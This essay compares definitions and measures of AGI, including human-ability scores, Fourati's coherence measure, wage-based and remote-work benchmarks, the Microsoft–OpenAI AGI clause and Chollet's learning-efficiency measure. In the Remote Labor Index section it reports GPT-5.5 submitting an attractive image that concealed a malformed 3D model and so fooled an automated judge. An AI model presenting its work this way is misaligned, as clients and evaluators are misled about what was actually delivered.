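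A system is an AGI if it scores 100%. Both models scored zero for memory storage because they could not reliably keep anything new from one conversation to the next, such as the name of someone the user introduced the day before. They also lost marks for retrieval because they often made facts up.

The definition is a set of task descriptions with examples, not a fixed test. Anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. This makes the definition harder to game and slower to go out of date, but also makes the scores less exact than they look. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

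Hendrycks and colleagues' list of ten domains differs considerably from DeepMind's list of ten faculties. They give a tenth of the marks to speed, whereas Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware. DeepMind's list has separate entries for attention, metacognition and social cognition, but Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills over several domains. Reading and mathematics, which make up a fifth of the Hendrycks score, are not faculties on DeepMind's list. Both groups started from research on the human mind, so agreeing to use humans as the standard doesn't settle which abilities to test.

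### Which people to compare with

*The Relativity of AGI* argues that "human-level" has no clear meaning, because people differ so much in their abilities, education, culture and access to tools. Each of the three proposals tries to address this by naming a different comparison group. Morris and colleagues compare systems with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a system's English writing only with that of literate people fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult.

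The choice of comparison group matters most for rare skills. Suppose one adult in twenty can read music. A machine that read it very badly would still outperform about 95% of a representative sample of adults, because they can't read it at all. Among people who read music, the same machine would rank near the bottom.

Aguilera Briones praises the Hendrycks definition for precisely specifying well-educated adults as its human standard. But Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier efforts, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Hendrycks and colleagues report no scores for such adults on their ten domains.

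Such adults would probably not score 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% stands for someone "highly proficient" who has mastered everything they test, not for anyone with a degree, although Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes it as the human level. A lawyer who has forgotten calculus would lose up to two percentage points, and one more if she couldn't judge simple patterns in music. Hendrycks and colleagues say they don't want to combine the knowledge of all educated people into a superhuman standard. Many educated people can do any given task on their list, but far fewer can do all of them.

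DeepMind's profiles have a similar problem. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median in all ten faculties would match at least half of their human sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median in all ten. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 (2<sup>10</sup>) would be. People who do well in one tend to do well in others, so the real share must be higher, but it can't be more than half and is probably much lower. A machine with this profile would be more evenly capable than most people in the sample.

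The standard also depends on when and where people live. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that schoolchildren who pass calculus do something that was far out of reach a few hundred years ago, but that this doesn't make them more intelligent than the adults of that time. A scholar from 1600 would lose most of the marks for mathematics and many for general knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral. Their definition therefore partly measures whether a machine has had a modern Western education, which is a different question from whether its intelligence is general.

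### Whether human tests work on machines

Psychologists have evidence that scores on their tests are related to a person's wider abilities, but they don't have the same evidence for machines. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine that scores well on a test like the bar exam can't necessarily do what a person with that score could do. Morris and colleagues likewise warn that researchers should check whether a human test is suitable for a computer before using it, since it may not measure the same ability.

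GPT-4's marks for reading and writing show how this can happen. It got full marks for writing clear, well-organised prose, but none for recognising letters, a task that includes filling in the missing letter of a word. A person who couldn't recognise letters would struggle to write an essay. GPT-4 can write one because language models receive text in chunks, often whole words or parts of words, rather than letter by letter. Burnell and colleagues suggest treating this way of receiving text as a separate kind of perception, and requiring an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it by eye.

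The same problem affects the theory behind the ten domains. Factor analysis groups human abilities by how they vary from one person to another, and a machine's abilities may not fall into the same groups. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies that found strong correlations between AI systems' abilities and the computing power used to train them. These correlations suggest that larger models tend to be better at many things, but they don't show that "working memory" or "visual processing" is a single ability in a machine.

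Another difficulty is that a company may have trained its model on questions very like those in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions or using similar new ones. They usually regard success on any particular set of questions as necessary but not sufficient for having the ability. These are sensible precautions against memorised answers, though they wouldn't show whether the test measures something different in a machine than in a person.

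A system can also use a strength to hide a weakness, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". A model with no long-term memory can reread everything it needs each time, if its context window (the amount of text it can consider at once) is large enough. A model that recalls facts badly can search for them. Hendrycks and colleagues think these methods give a false impression of generality. Rereading takes a lot of computation, and they think it fails when a job requires weeks of accumulated experience.

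Burnell and colleagues are more willing to accept such methods. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and people will use the whole system anyway. They recognise that a model would seem more intelligent whenever someone gave it a better harness (the software around it), much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If the system can search the Internet during a test about historical events, the result doesn't measure its memory.

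The two groups could therefore disagree about a machine that wrote notes after every conversation and always consulted them at the right moment. Since both define AGI by what a system can do, the notes should arguably count if the machine remembers as well as a person in every situation the test is meant to cover. Hendrycks and colleagues have good reason to doubt that notes work that well, but researchers should test this rather than rule it out by definition.

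### Whether strengths can offset weaknesses

Suppose one system scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth, while another scores 60% in all ten. The first averages 90% and the second 60%. But if the missing ability is reasoning or memory, many people would call the second system more general.

A geometric mean gives the opposite ranking. For ten scores, it is the tenth root of their product. A single zero makes the product zero, so the first system scores 0%, while the second still scores 60%.

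In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that an ordinary average is the wrong way to combine the ten domains. He points out that people's abilities depend on one another, and that someone with an extreme weakness in one is usually impaired overall. The weakest component also often limits what an engineered system can do. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly compare a mind to an engine whose defective parts limit its total power, a comparison that is hard to reconcile with adding up domain scores.

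Fourati's alternative uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*. For *n* scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>n</sub>, the average is

*M*<sub>p</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>n</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

When *p* is 1, *M*<sub>p</sub> is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull *M*<sub>p</sub> down more. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* approaches minus infinity. Fourati's measure is the mean value of *M*<sub>p</sub> as *p* runs from −1 to 1. He reports 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

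Fourati's figure for GPT-5 needs two small corrections because he used a total of 58% instead of the current 57% and replaced zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the calculation from failing. The replacement is why he reports a geometric mean of 16% when the true value is 0. With the current total and true zeros, his measure gives GPT-5 about 22%, which still supports his conclusion that the model was much less balanced than its average suggests.

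| Profile | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine domains at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | about 36% |
| All ten domains at 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | about 22% |
| GPT-5 with 1% of the marks for memory storage | 57% | about 39% | about 36% |

The last row shows a weakness of the measure. If GPT-5 had earned a hundredth of the marks for memory storage instead of none, its memory would still be almost useless, but its score would rise by about 14 percentage points. The score also depends on the range chosen for *p*. For any system that scores zero on any ability, the half of the range below *p* = 0 contributes nothing, so averaging from 0 to 1 instead would double GPT-5's score to about 44%. Fourati points out that his figure is close to GPT-5's results on a difficult set of abstract puzzles (between 10% and 18%, depending on the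 version), but the two scales are so different that there is no reason to expect their percentages to agree.

A deeper problem is that a zero can depend on how the domains are divided. McGrew's list of broad abilities treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues split them into two domains. GPT-5 scored 0% on storage and 40% on retrieval, so it would have scored 20% on a combined domain. Its geometric mean over the resulting nine domains would be about 54% instead of 0%, with no change in the model. Finer divisions have the opposite effect. Only three of GPT-5's ten domains (general knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing) contain no zero scores, so applying the geometric mean within each domain as well would reduce the other seven to zero.

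Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated much of the objection. They write that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. Because the total "could be misleading", they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. They also describe equal weighting as one reasonable choice among many, made to prioritize breadth.

A stronger reply would be that their threshold for AGI is 100%, which a system can reach only with full marks in every domain, whichever average someone uses. Strengths can therefore offset weaknesses when people use lower scores to judge how close a system is to AGI, but not when they decide whether it is one. Fourati's criticism is a good argument against reading 57% as "more than halfway to AGI", but not against the definition itself.

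However, requiring full marks in every ability would exclude people who are obviously intelligent, just as the coffee test excludes paralysed people. A deaf mathematician would lose most of the marks for auditory processing, and a blind novelist would lose most of those for visual processing. Long-term memory seems more essential than hearing or sight, since someone who could learn nothing new couldn't cope with most unfamiliar situations, even though they might still reason well from moment to moment.

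A compromise is to set a pass mark for each ability instead of demanding perfection. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes something similar. It groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and requires a system's worst result in each family to reach a threshold. A strong result on one test therefore can't make up for a failure on another. The paper's AGI level also requires sustained self-improvement, but pass marks can be used without that requirement. Evaluators could base the pass marks on ordinary people's scores, and leave out abilities that people can lack without being any less intelligent. They would need some basis other than the list of human abilities for deciding which ones to leave out.

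## Doing the work that people are paid for

Researchers who start from human psychology disagree about which abilities an AGI needs. Economic definitions start instead from the jobs that employers advertise and the wages they offer. Under these definitions, a machine is an AGI if it can do the work that people are paid for, whatever abilities that work takes.

### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" in his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*. AI programs pass if they can perform "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines do acceptably.

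Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces Nilsson's sample of 22 jobs from an American job-listing service. The sample includes computer programmer and paralegal, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide and marriage counsellor, so a program that only exchanges text would fail his test. It also includes housekeeping, of which making coffee in a stranger's home is only a small part. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult. He answered by asking what else "human-level" could mean, since humans do all of those things.

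No single person does every job that people are paid for. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes a vocational exam for each important job and says that one person probably couldn't pass a long list of them. But it adds that an unusually able person might pass nearly all of them with a lifetime to train for each, and that a machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could train much faster. This is reasonable, but it changes the test from already knowing every job to being able to learn each one.

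Nilsson would probably have welcomed this change. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, quote him as arguing for "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than special-purpose ones. They took his goal as a starting point because human intelligence seemed too varied for a fine-grained measure. But his preference for general systems is advice about how to build the machines, and the test doesn't enforce it. A thousand narrow programs that each did one job would raise the fraction of automated jobs just as much as one program that had learned a thousand. To define AGI, the test must also require that a single system do the work.

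Nilsson also required only that machines could do the jobs, not that employers had automated them, partly because he expected many present jobs to disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, separate capability from deployment in a similar way, and they cite an expert survey in which the choice of target greatly affected the forecast. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour, which they describe as also requiring deployment.

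### The definition in OpenAI's charter

The best-known economic definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Outperform" sets a higher standard than Nilsson did, since he asked only for acceptable work. A machine that equalled people at every job would meet his standard but not OpenAI's. Sarma and colleagues, in a report for the research organisation RAND, use a milder version that requires performance "at or above human level" and puts less emphasis on autonomy.

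The charter's plural "systems", like Nilsson's test, leaves open whether one system must do most of the work or many specialised ones could share it. OpenAI has not always used this definition. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work.

There is a good case for using work as the standard. Jobs are varied, and even a modest one combines abilities that psychologists would test separately. A hotel manager sets prices, calms an angry guest and notices that a ceiling stain is growing. Mistakes at work also have consequences that mistakes on a test don't. If the manager ignores the stain, the ceiling may come down. The people who judge the work are often spending their own money, so they have little reason to be impressed by a clever answer that doesn't solve their problem.

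In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposes judging a machine by its results. He would give it $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. He says he wants to know what the machine can achieve, not whether it is "intelligent as such". That makes the proposal a poor definition of AGI, since a system built only to sell goods online might pass, and a generally intelligent one might fail through bad luck with its products.

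The "Turing-AGI Test" is also based on work but is harder to prepare for. As *how to test for artificial general intelligence* describes it, a judge designs several days of remote work, and a machine passes if it performs as well as a skilled human. The judge might first train the machine as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls, giving it feedback along the way. Developers can't build the machine around the job because the judge chooses it. The test also includes training, so it measures some of the educability that Nilsson wanted.

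### What "most" leaves open

The charter doesn't specify a unit for measuring "most". Suppose a small economy employs only analysts, clerks and manual workers, and an AI system outperforms the analysts and clerks but can't do the manual work.

| Occupation | Workers | Annual wage | Total wages | Does the system outperform them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 10 | $80,000 | $800,000 | Yes |
| Clerks | 10 | $40,000 | $400,000 | Yes |
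| Builders and carers | 45 | $40,000 | $1,800,000 | No |
| **Total** | **65** | | **$3,000,000** | |

The system covers two of the three occupations (67%), but only 20 of the 65 workers (31%) and $1.2 million of the $3 million in wages (40%). It is an AGI if "most work" means most occupations, but not if it means most workers or most pay. The share of occupations also depends on how they are grouped. If a statistician listed builders and carers separately, the system would cover only two of four occupations and would no longer qualify by that measure either.

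Wages, which seem the natural unit for "economically valuable" work, change when machines take over. If the system does everything the analysts and clerks did for a tenth of the price, and customers buy the same amount as before, spending on that work falls from $1.2 million to $120,000. Total spending is now $1.92 million, so the system's share is only about 6%, down from 40%, even though it is just as capable as before. If the analysts and clerks then found new jobs that the system couldn't do, its share would fall further. A machine could keep taking over work for decades without accounting for most of what people pay for.

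One solution is to fix the list of work and its prices on a particular date. The Remote Labor Index, a test of how much online freelance work AI can do, includes a measure of this kind. Its developers, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, call it "autoflation", the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of a fixed set of projects when a customer always uses the cheapest acceptable worker:

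autoflation = 1 − (cost using the cheapest acceptable worker for each project ÷ cost using people for all of them)

In the small economy, this is 1 − 1.92/3, or 36%, and it doesn't fall when the work becomes cheaper. But a fixed list goes out of date. In a country where nearly everyone farmed, an autonomous machine that ploughed, sowed and harvested would have outperformed humans at most of the listed work, but it would still have been narrow AI.

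Mazeika and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier automation in this respect. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but it couldn't do the jobs they moved to next. They expect that an AI able to do all current remote work "without overfitting", or being fitted too closely to the particular tasks on the list, would have many of people's general cognitive skills and could take on new jobs as they arose. This seems plausible, but the argument depends mostly on the condition about overfitting, and the only way to check that is to try the system on jobs its developers hadn't seen.

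Measuring work by wages also leaves out unpaid work. A home health aide who washes and feeds an old man adds to the total, but his daughter adds nothing when she does the same on Sundays. This needn't matter if paid work is only a sample of what people can do, but if someone takes the charter literally, whether a machine is intelligent would depend partly on who gets paid.

The charter also doesn't mention what the machine may cost. A system that did a clerk's job perfectly for $1 million a year would outperform the clerk, but nobody would pay for it. AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies the future of AI, warns that it is hard to estimate how long it would take to get from a human-level AI at any cost to one cheap enough that it might replace a worker.

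### GDPval

Two benchmarks from October 2025 tried to measure directly how much paid work AI can do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, covers nine sectors that each produced more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the occupation's tasks were digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work.

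For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same field compared unlabelled work by models and by people, spending more than an hour on each comparison on average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. Two equally good professionals would each score at least 50% on this measure, so the model was close to parity on these tasks more than a year ago.

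The tasks were easier than a job in one important way, because the instructions contained all the context a worker would need. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the missing context. Employees have to do this all the time, and so would a machine that met the any-context criterion.

Their cost figures show why a good score doesn't translate directly into automated work. A professional's work on one task cost $361 on average, while GPT-5 cost less than a dollar. But someone has to review the result, at an average cost of $86. The experts preferred GPT-5's work in 39% of cases, so a demanding employer would have a professional redo the other 61%. The expected cost of trying the model first is therefore

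$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307

The model is 474 times cheaper than the professional, but using it saves only about 15%. That figure leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. Other experts rated the seriousness of GPT-5's failures and judged roughly 3% to be catastrophic. The calculation also somewhat understates the possible savings, since an employer who learned which tasks the model did well could use it only for those.

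Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing fields by their share of the economy in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They recommend testing the fields where advanced AI will have the most impact, such as chip design and biology, and they deliberately left government and real estate out of their own benchmark. They are promoting a rival product, and their approach suits a different purpose from testing whether AI can do most work. That test has to include the ordinary parts of the economy, even if they would gain little from a better model.

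### The Remote Labor Index

GPT-5 was also tested on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, and it completed 1.7% of the projects. Mazeika and colleagues built the index from 240 projects, most of which they bought from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. Each project has a written brief, any files the client supplied and the professional's finished work. The projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. They include architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs and video games, whereas earlier benchmarks concentrated on software, research and writing.

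Three human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. An agent's score, its "automation rate", is the percentage of projects that pass. The best agent in 2025, Manus, scored 2.5%. The projects it completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so its score would have halved if Mazeika and colleagues had counted money instead of projects. Many failures were basic. Nearly 18% of the AI deliverables had corrupt or unusable files, and other failures included an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

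Progress since then has been fast. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that model's successor, Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* puts the new model at 41.3%, well ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%), GPT-6 Astra (20.8%) and Fable 5.1 (17.9%).

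Part of the rise up to mid-2026 may be due to better harnesses. The Center for AI Safety, which created the index with Scale AI, gave each of the newer models a computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a critic, a separate AI agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. These additions make the scores a less exact measure of how much the models themselves have improved. The budget for Fable 5 was up to $150 per project, not far below the median human price of $200.

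The Center's attempt to replace human evaluators shows why it matters who judges the work. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, but people gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed, which an evaluator had to open the 3D file to discover. Human evaluators are better at checking this, though they are only imagining themselves as clients and have no money at stake.

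The 41.3% score is not the share of remote jobs that Fable 5.2 can do, because a freelancer whose clients rejected more than half of her projects would soon lose them. The score might be more useful to an employer if the successes were concentrated in a few kinds of project, because the system could then take over those entirely. The length of a project is little help in predicting success. The Center for AI Safety found that the models it tested did no worse on projects that took people longer, and that they still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

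### What a test of remote work leaves out

The index omits much remote work, mostly for practical reasons. Mazeika and colleagues started from the 64 categories used by Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and ended with 23. They excluded work that involves dealing with a client, such as tutoring; work done in a team, such as project management; and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. They acknowledge that an AI could score 100% and still be worse than people at the kinds of work they didn't test.

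These exclusions make the index easier in the ways that matter most for generality. A tutor has to notice when a pupil nods without understanding, and a project manager has to respond when two colleagues stop speaking to each other. Neither can work from a complete brief, because what they do changes the situation.

An index of computer work also leaves out physical work, and robots are still unreliable in unfamiliar homes. In the small economy, a perfect score on such an index would cover at most the analysts and clerks, who are 31% of the workers. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI that equals most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. He admits that this definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

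A test at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, comes closer to a real job. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that the institute gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, and staff judged their work by the standards they apply to one another's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about two-thirds of the requirements on average. In November, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none reached the standard the institute expects of an employee. These are tasks that staff would otherwise have to do, though one small research organisation is hardly representative of the economy.

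### The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years, a great deal of money depended on what counted as AGI. When Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that under the companies' agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it.

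The charter's definition was too loose for this purpose, since the companies could have disagreed about what "most" and "outperform" meant. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial threshold the year before. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

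Profits are a poor sign of generality, though they are far easier to estimate than intelligence. A narrow system that was very good at choosing advertisements might earn $100 billion. A fully general one might earn almost nothing if competitors offered equally good systems at cost, for the same reason that the analysts' and clerks' share of spending collapsed in the small economy. The threshold was a sensible way to ensure that investors got their money before Microsoft lost its rights, but it makes little sense as a definition of AGI.

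In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified such a declaration or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel's members would still have needed a definition of AGI to apply.

On April 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the AGI trigger with fixed dates. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products now runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". In the same month, OpenAI published new principles that put less emphasis on AGI than its charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

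This history is good evidence that the charter's definition can't settle a dispute between parties with opposing interests, because OpenAI and Microsoft added first a sum of money and then a panel to make it workable. It is weaker evidence that the companies dropped the clause because AGI is hard to define. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* says the immediate reason for renegotiating was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract.

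The change also doesn't show that the concept of AGI is empty. The law uses an eighteenth birthday in place of maturity because courts can check a date of birth, but maturity still exists. The fixed dates helped Microsoft within months. When Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, his opinion had no effect on the licence.

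## Learning new skills as efficiently as people do

Nilsson hoped for machines that people could teach to do thousands of jobs, but GDPval and the Remote Labor Index score only what a machine can already do. The last of the main definitions judges a system by its ability to learn, meaning how well it copes with tasks that neither it nor its makers prepared for and how much practice it needs to master them.

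### How developers can buy skill

The best-known version of this view comes from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of a machine's intelligence because developers can produce as much skill as they like. They can build their own knowledge of the task into the program, as the makers of Deep Blue did for chess, or supply enormous amounts of training data.

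OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, is an example of skill gained through a large amount of training data. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

In the extreme case, a program could store a vast number of situations with the right move for each. In a new situation, it would find the most similar stored one and copy the move. With unlimited data, such a program could master any video game, but it would fail in a situation unlike those it had stored.

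People reasonably treat each other's skills as signs of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it, and could probably have learned other things too. This inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill in a different way. Some AI researchers complain that critics stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. Chollet replies that the intelligence was in the programmers who worked out how to do the task, and that their program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

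### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. His measure takes three things into account:

- priors, the relevant knowledge that the system starts with
- experience, the relevant new information that it receives during practice
- generalization difficulty, which is roughly how far the test differs from the practice

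Like Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, the measure uses the lengths of computer programs. It defines three quantities in terms of the shortest program that does a task well enough. The system's priors are the share of that program that its starting knowledge already supplies. Its experience is the information about the program that each practice trial offers and the system hasn't yet absorbed, added up over all trials and divided by the program's length. The generalization difficulty is the share of the program that is still missing after combining the system's starting knowledge with the simplest program that would have done perfectly in practice.

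Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. Suppose a system learns that the label for −0.75 is "false" and the label for 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that only positive numbers are "true". But the next number, −0.1, is also labeled "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The simplest rule that fits past examples can therefore leave out something the system will need later. If it leaves out nothing the system will need, the generalization difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the system's score.

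For a system that always reaches the required skill, each task contributes

*ω* × *θ* × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)

where *ω* is the value that people place on the task, *θ* is the required skill, *GD* is the generalization difficulty, *P* is the system's priors and *E* is its experience. A system that only sometimes reaches the required skill gets proportionately less. The final score is the average over all the tasks in the chosen range. Chollet chose tasks that matter to people, and rejected Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure every kind of intelligence on one absolute scale.

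### Equal skill from 10 trials and from 10,000

Suppose two systems become equally good at a new card game, but one plays ten practice hands once each while the other has to play the same ten hands 1,000 times each. They would get the same score on a test that measured only skill.

To apply Chollet's formula, suppose that the shortest program that plays the game well is 1,000 bits long. Both systems start with 200 of those bits, so their priors are 0.2, and the generalization difficulty is 0.5 for both. Each hand contains 80 of the 800 missing bits. The fast learner learns all 80 the first time, so its experience is 10 × 80 / 1,000 = 0.8. The slow learner learns very little from each trial, so most of the information is still new to it when it sees the same hand again. The amount left to learn from each hand falls from 80 bits to 0 and averages 40, so the slow learner's experience is 10,000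 × 40 / 1,000 = 400.

A third system needs only one trial because its developers knew the game and built in 950 of the 1,000 bits. Only 50 bits are missing, so the generalization difficulty is at most 0.05. Suppose it is 0.03.

| System | Practice trials | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | *GD* / (*P* + *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
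| Slow learner | 10,000 | 0.2 | 400 | 0.5 | about 0.001 |
| Pre-programmed system | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The fast learner scores about 400 times as much as the slow one and far more than the pre-programmed system, which would have ranked first if the measure had counted only trials.

As with universal intelligence, nobody can calculate these numbers exactly for a real system. Chollet offers the formula as a guide to designing tests.

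Under Chollet's definition, a machine that could already do every existing human job would get a low score, because it would have almost nothing left to learn. This may seem odd, but he accepts it because he regards skill as a product of intelligence, not as intelligence itself. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. The doubt seems justified if we want to know what a machine can do for an employer today. But if the job changes next year, the employer will also care how quickly the machine can learn the new version.

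### Wang and Bennett on adaptation

Pei Wang has defined intelligence since 1995 as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) explains that a system in this position has limited speed and memory, must respond in time to new tasks that may arrive at any moment, and can't restrict what those tasks are about. An ordinary program for sorting names doesn't face these conditions, because its programmers gave it a correct procedure and enough time to run it. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", as in animal instinct, however impressive that ability is.

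Chollet's score depends on reaching a required level of skill, whereas Wang considers a system adaptive if it adjusts sensibly in the light of its experience, even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) reply that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role, as it does when people call an animal or a human expert intelligent. This seems right for a definition of AGI, because a machine could always adapt sensibly and still be unable to do most of what people do. Wang's definition has the advantage of including time pressure, which Chollet's formula leaves out.

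Xu concludes from a similar definition that typical machine-learning systems show intelligence during training but none afterwards, when they only apply what they have learned. This distinction is harder to draw for language models, because they can work out the rules of a new game within a single conversation after training has ended.

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, defines an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such a system would decide what is worth finding out, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against using it. Bennett considers both how much data a system needs to adapt and how much energy it uses. This standard is demanding, because many obviously intelligent people have never designed a useful experiment.

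Bennett criticizes Chollet, and Legg and Hutter, for treating intelligence as a property of software alone. He writes success as

*f*<sub>3</sub>(*f*<sub>2</sub>(*f*<sub>1</sub>))

where *f*<sub>1</sub> is the software, *f*<sub>2</sub> is the hardware that turns it into behavior, and *f*<sub>3</sub> is the environment, which determines whether the behavior succeeds. Changing *f*<sub>2</sub> or *f*<sub>3</sub> can change the result even though the software stays the same. The objection is related to the problem of the reference machine, which is probably less serious for Chollet because he doesn't use program lengths as exponents. But Bennett's general point turned out to matter in practice. On the latest version of Chollet's own test, one model scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the software around it.

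### The ARC puzzles

Chollet published the first version of that test, now called ARC-AGI-1, together with his definition. Its puzzles require only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, basic assumptions that people share from early childhood. For example, objects don't vanish for no reason, some things pursue goals, and small quantities can be added and compared.

Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker then sees a new first grid and has to draw the second. In one puzzle, the rule is to move a red object towards a blue one until they touch. Knowing this rule doesn't help with another puzzle, which asks for the shape that appears most often.

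Chollet acknowledged that nobody had shown that a good score on the test predicted success at anything else. He compared his hopes for the test to those of Allen Newell, who had expected in 1973 that progress in computer chess would lead to broader abilities.

The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did poorly until late 2024, when OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, did much better. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet had founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop to run the tests, released a harder set called ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about five minutes each on average, compared with 30 seconds for the first set.

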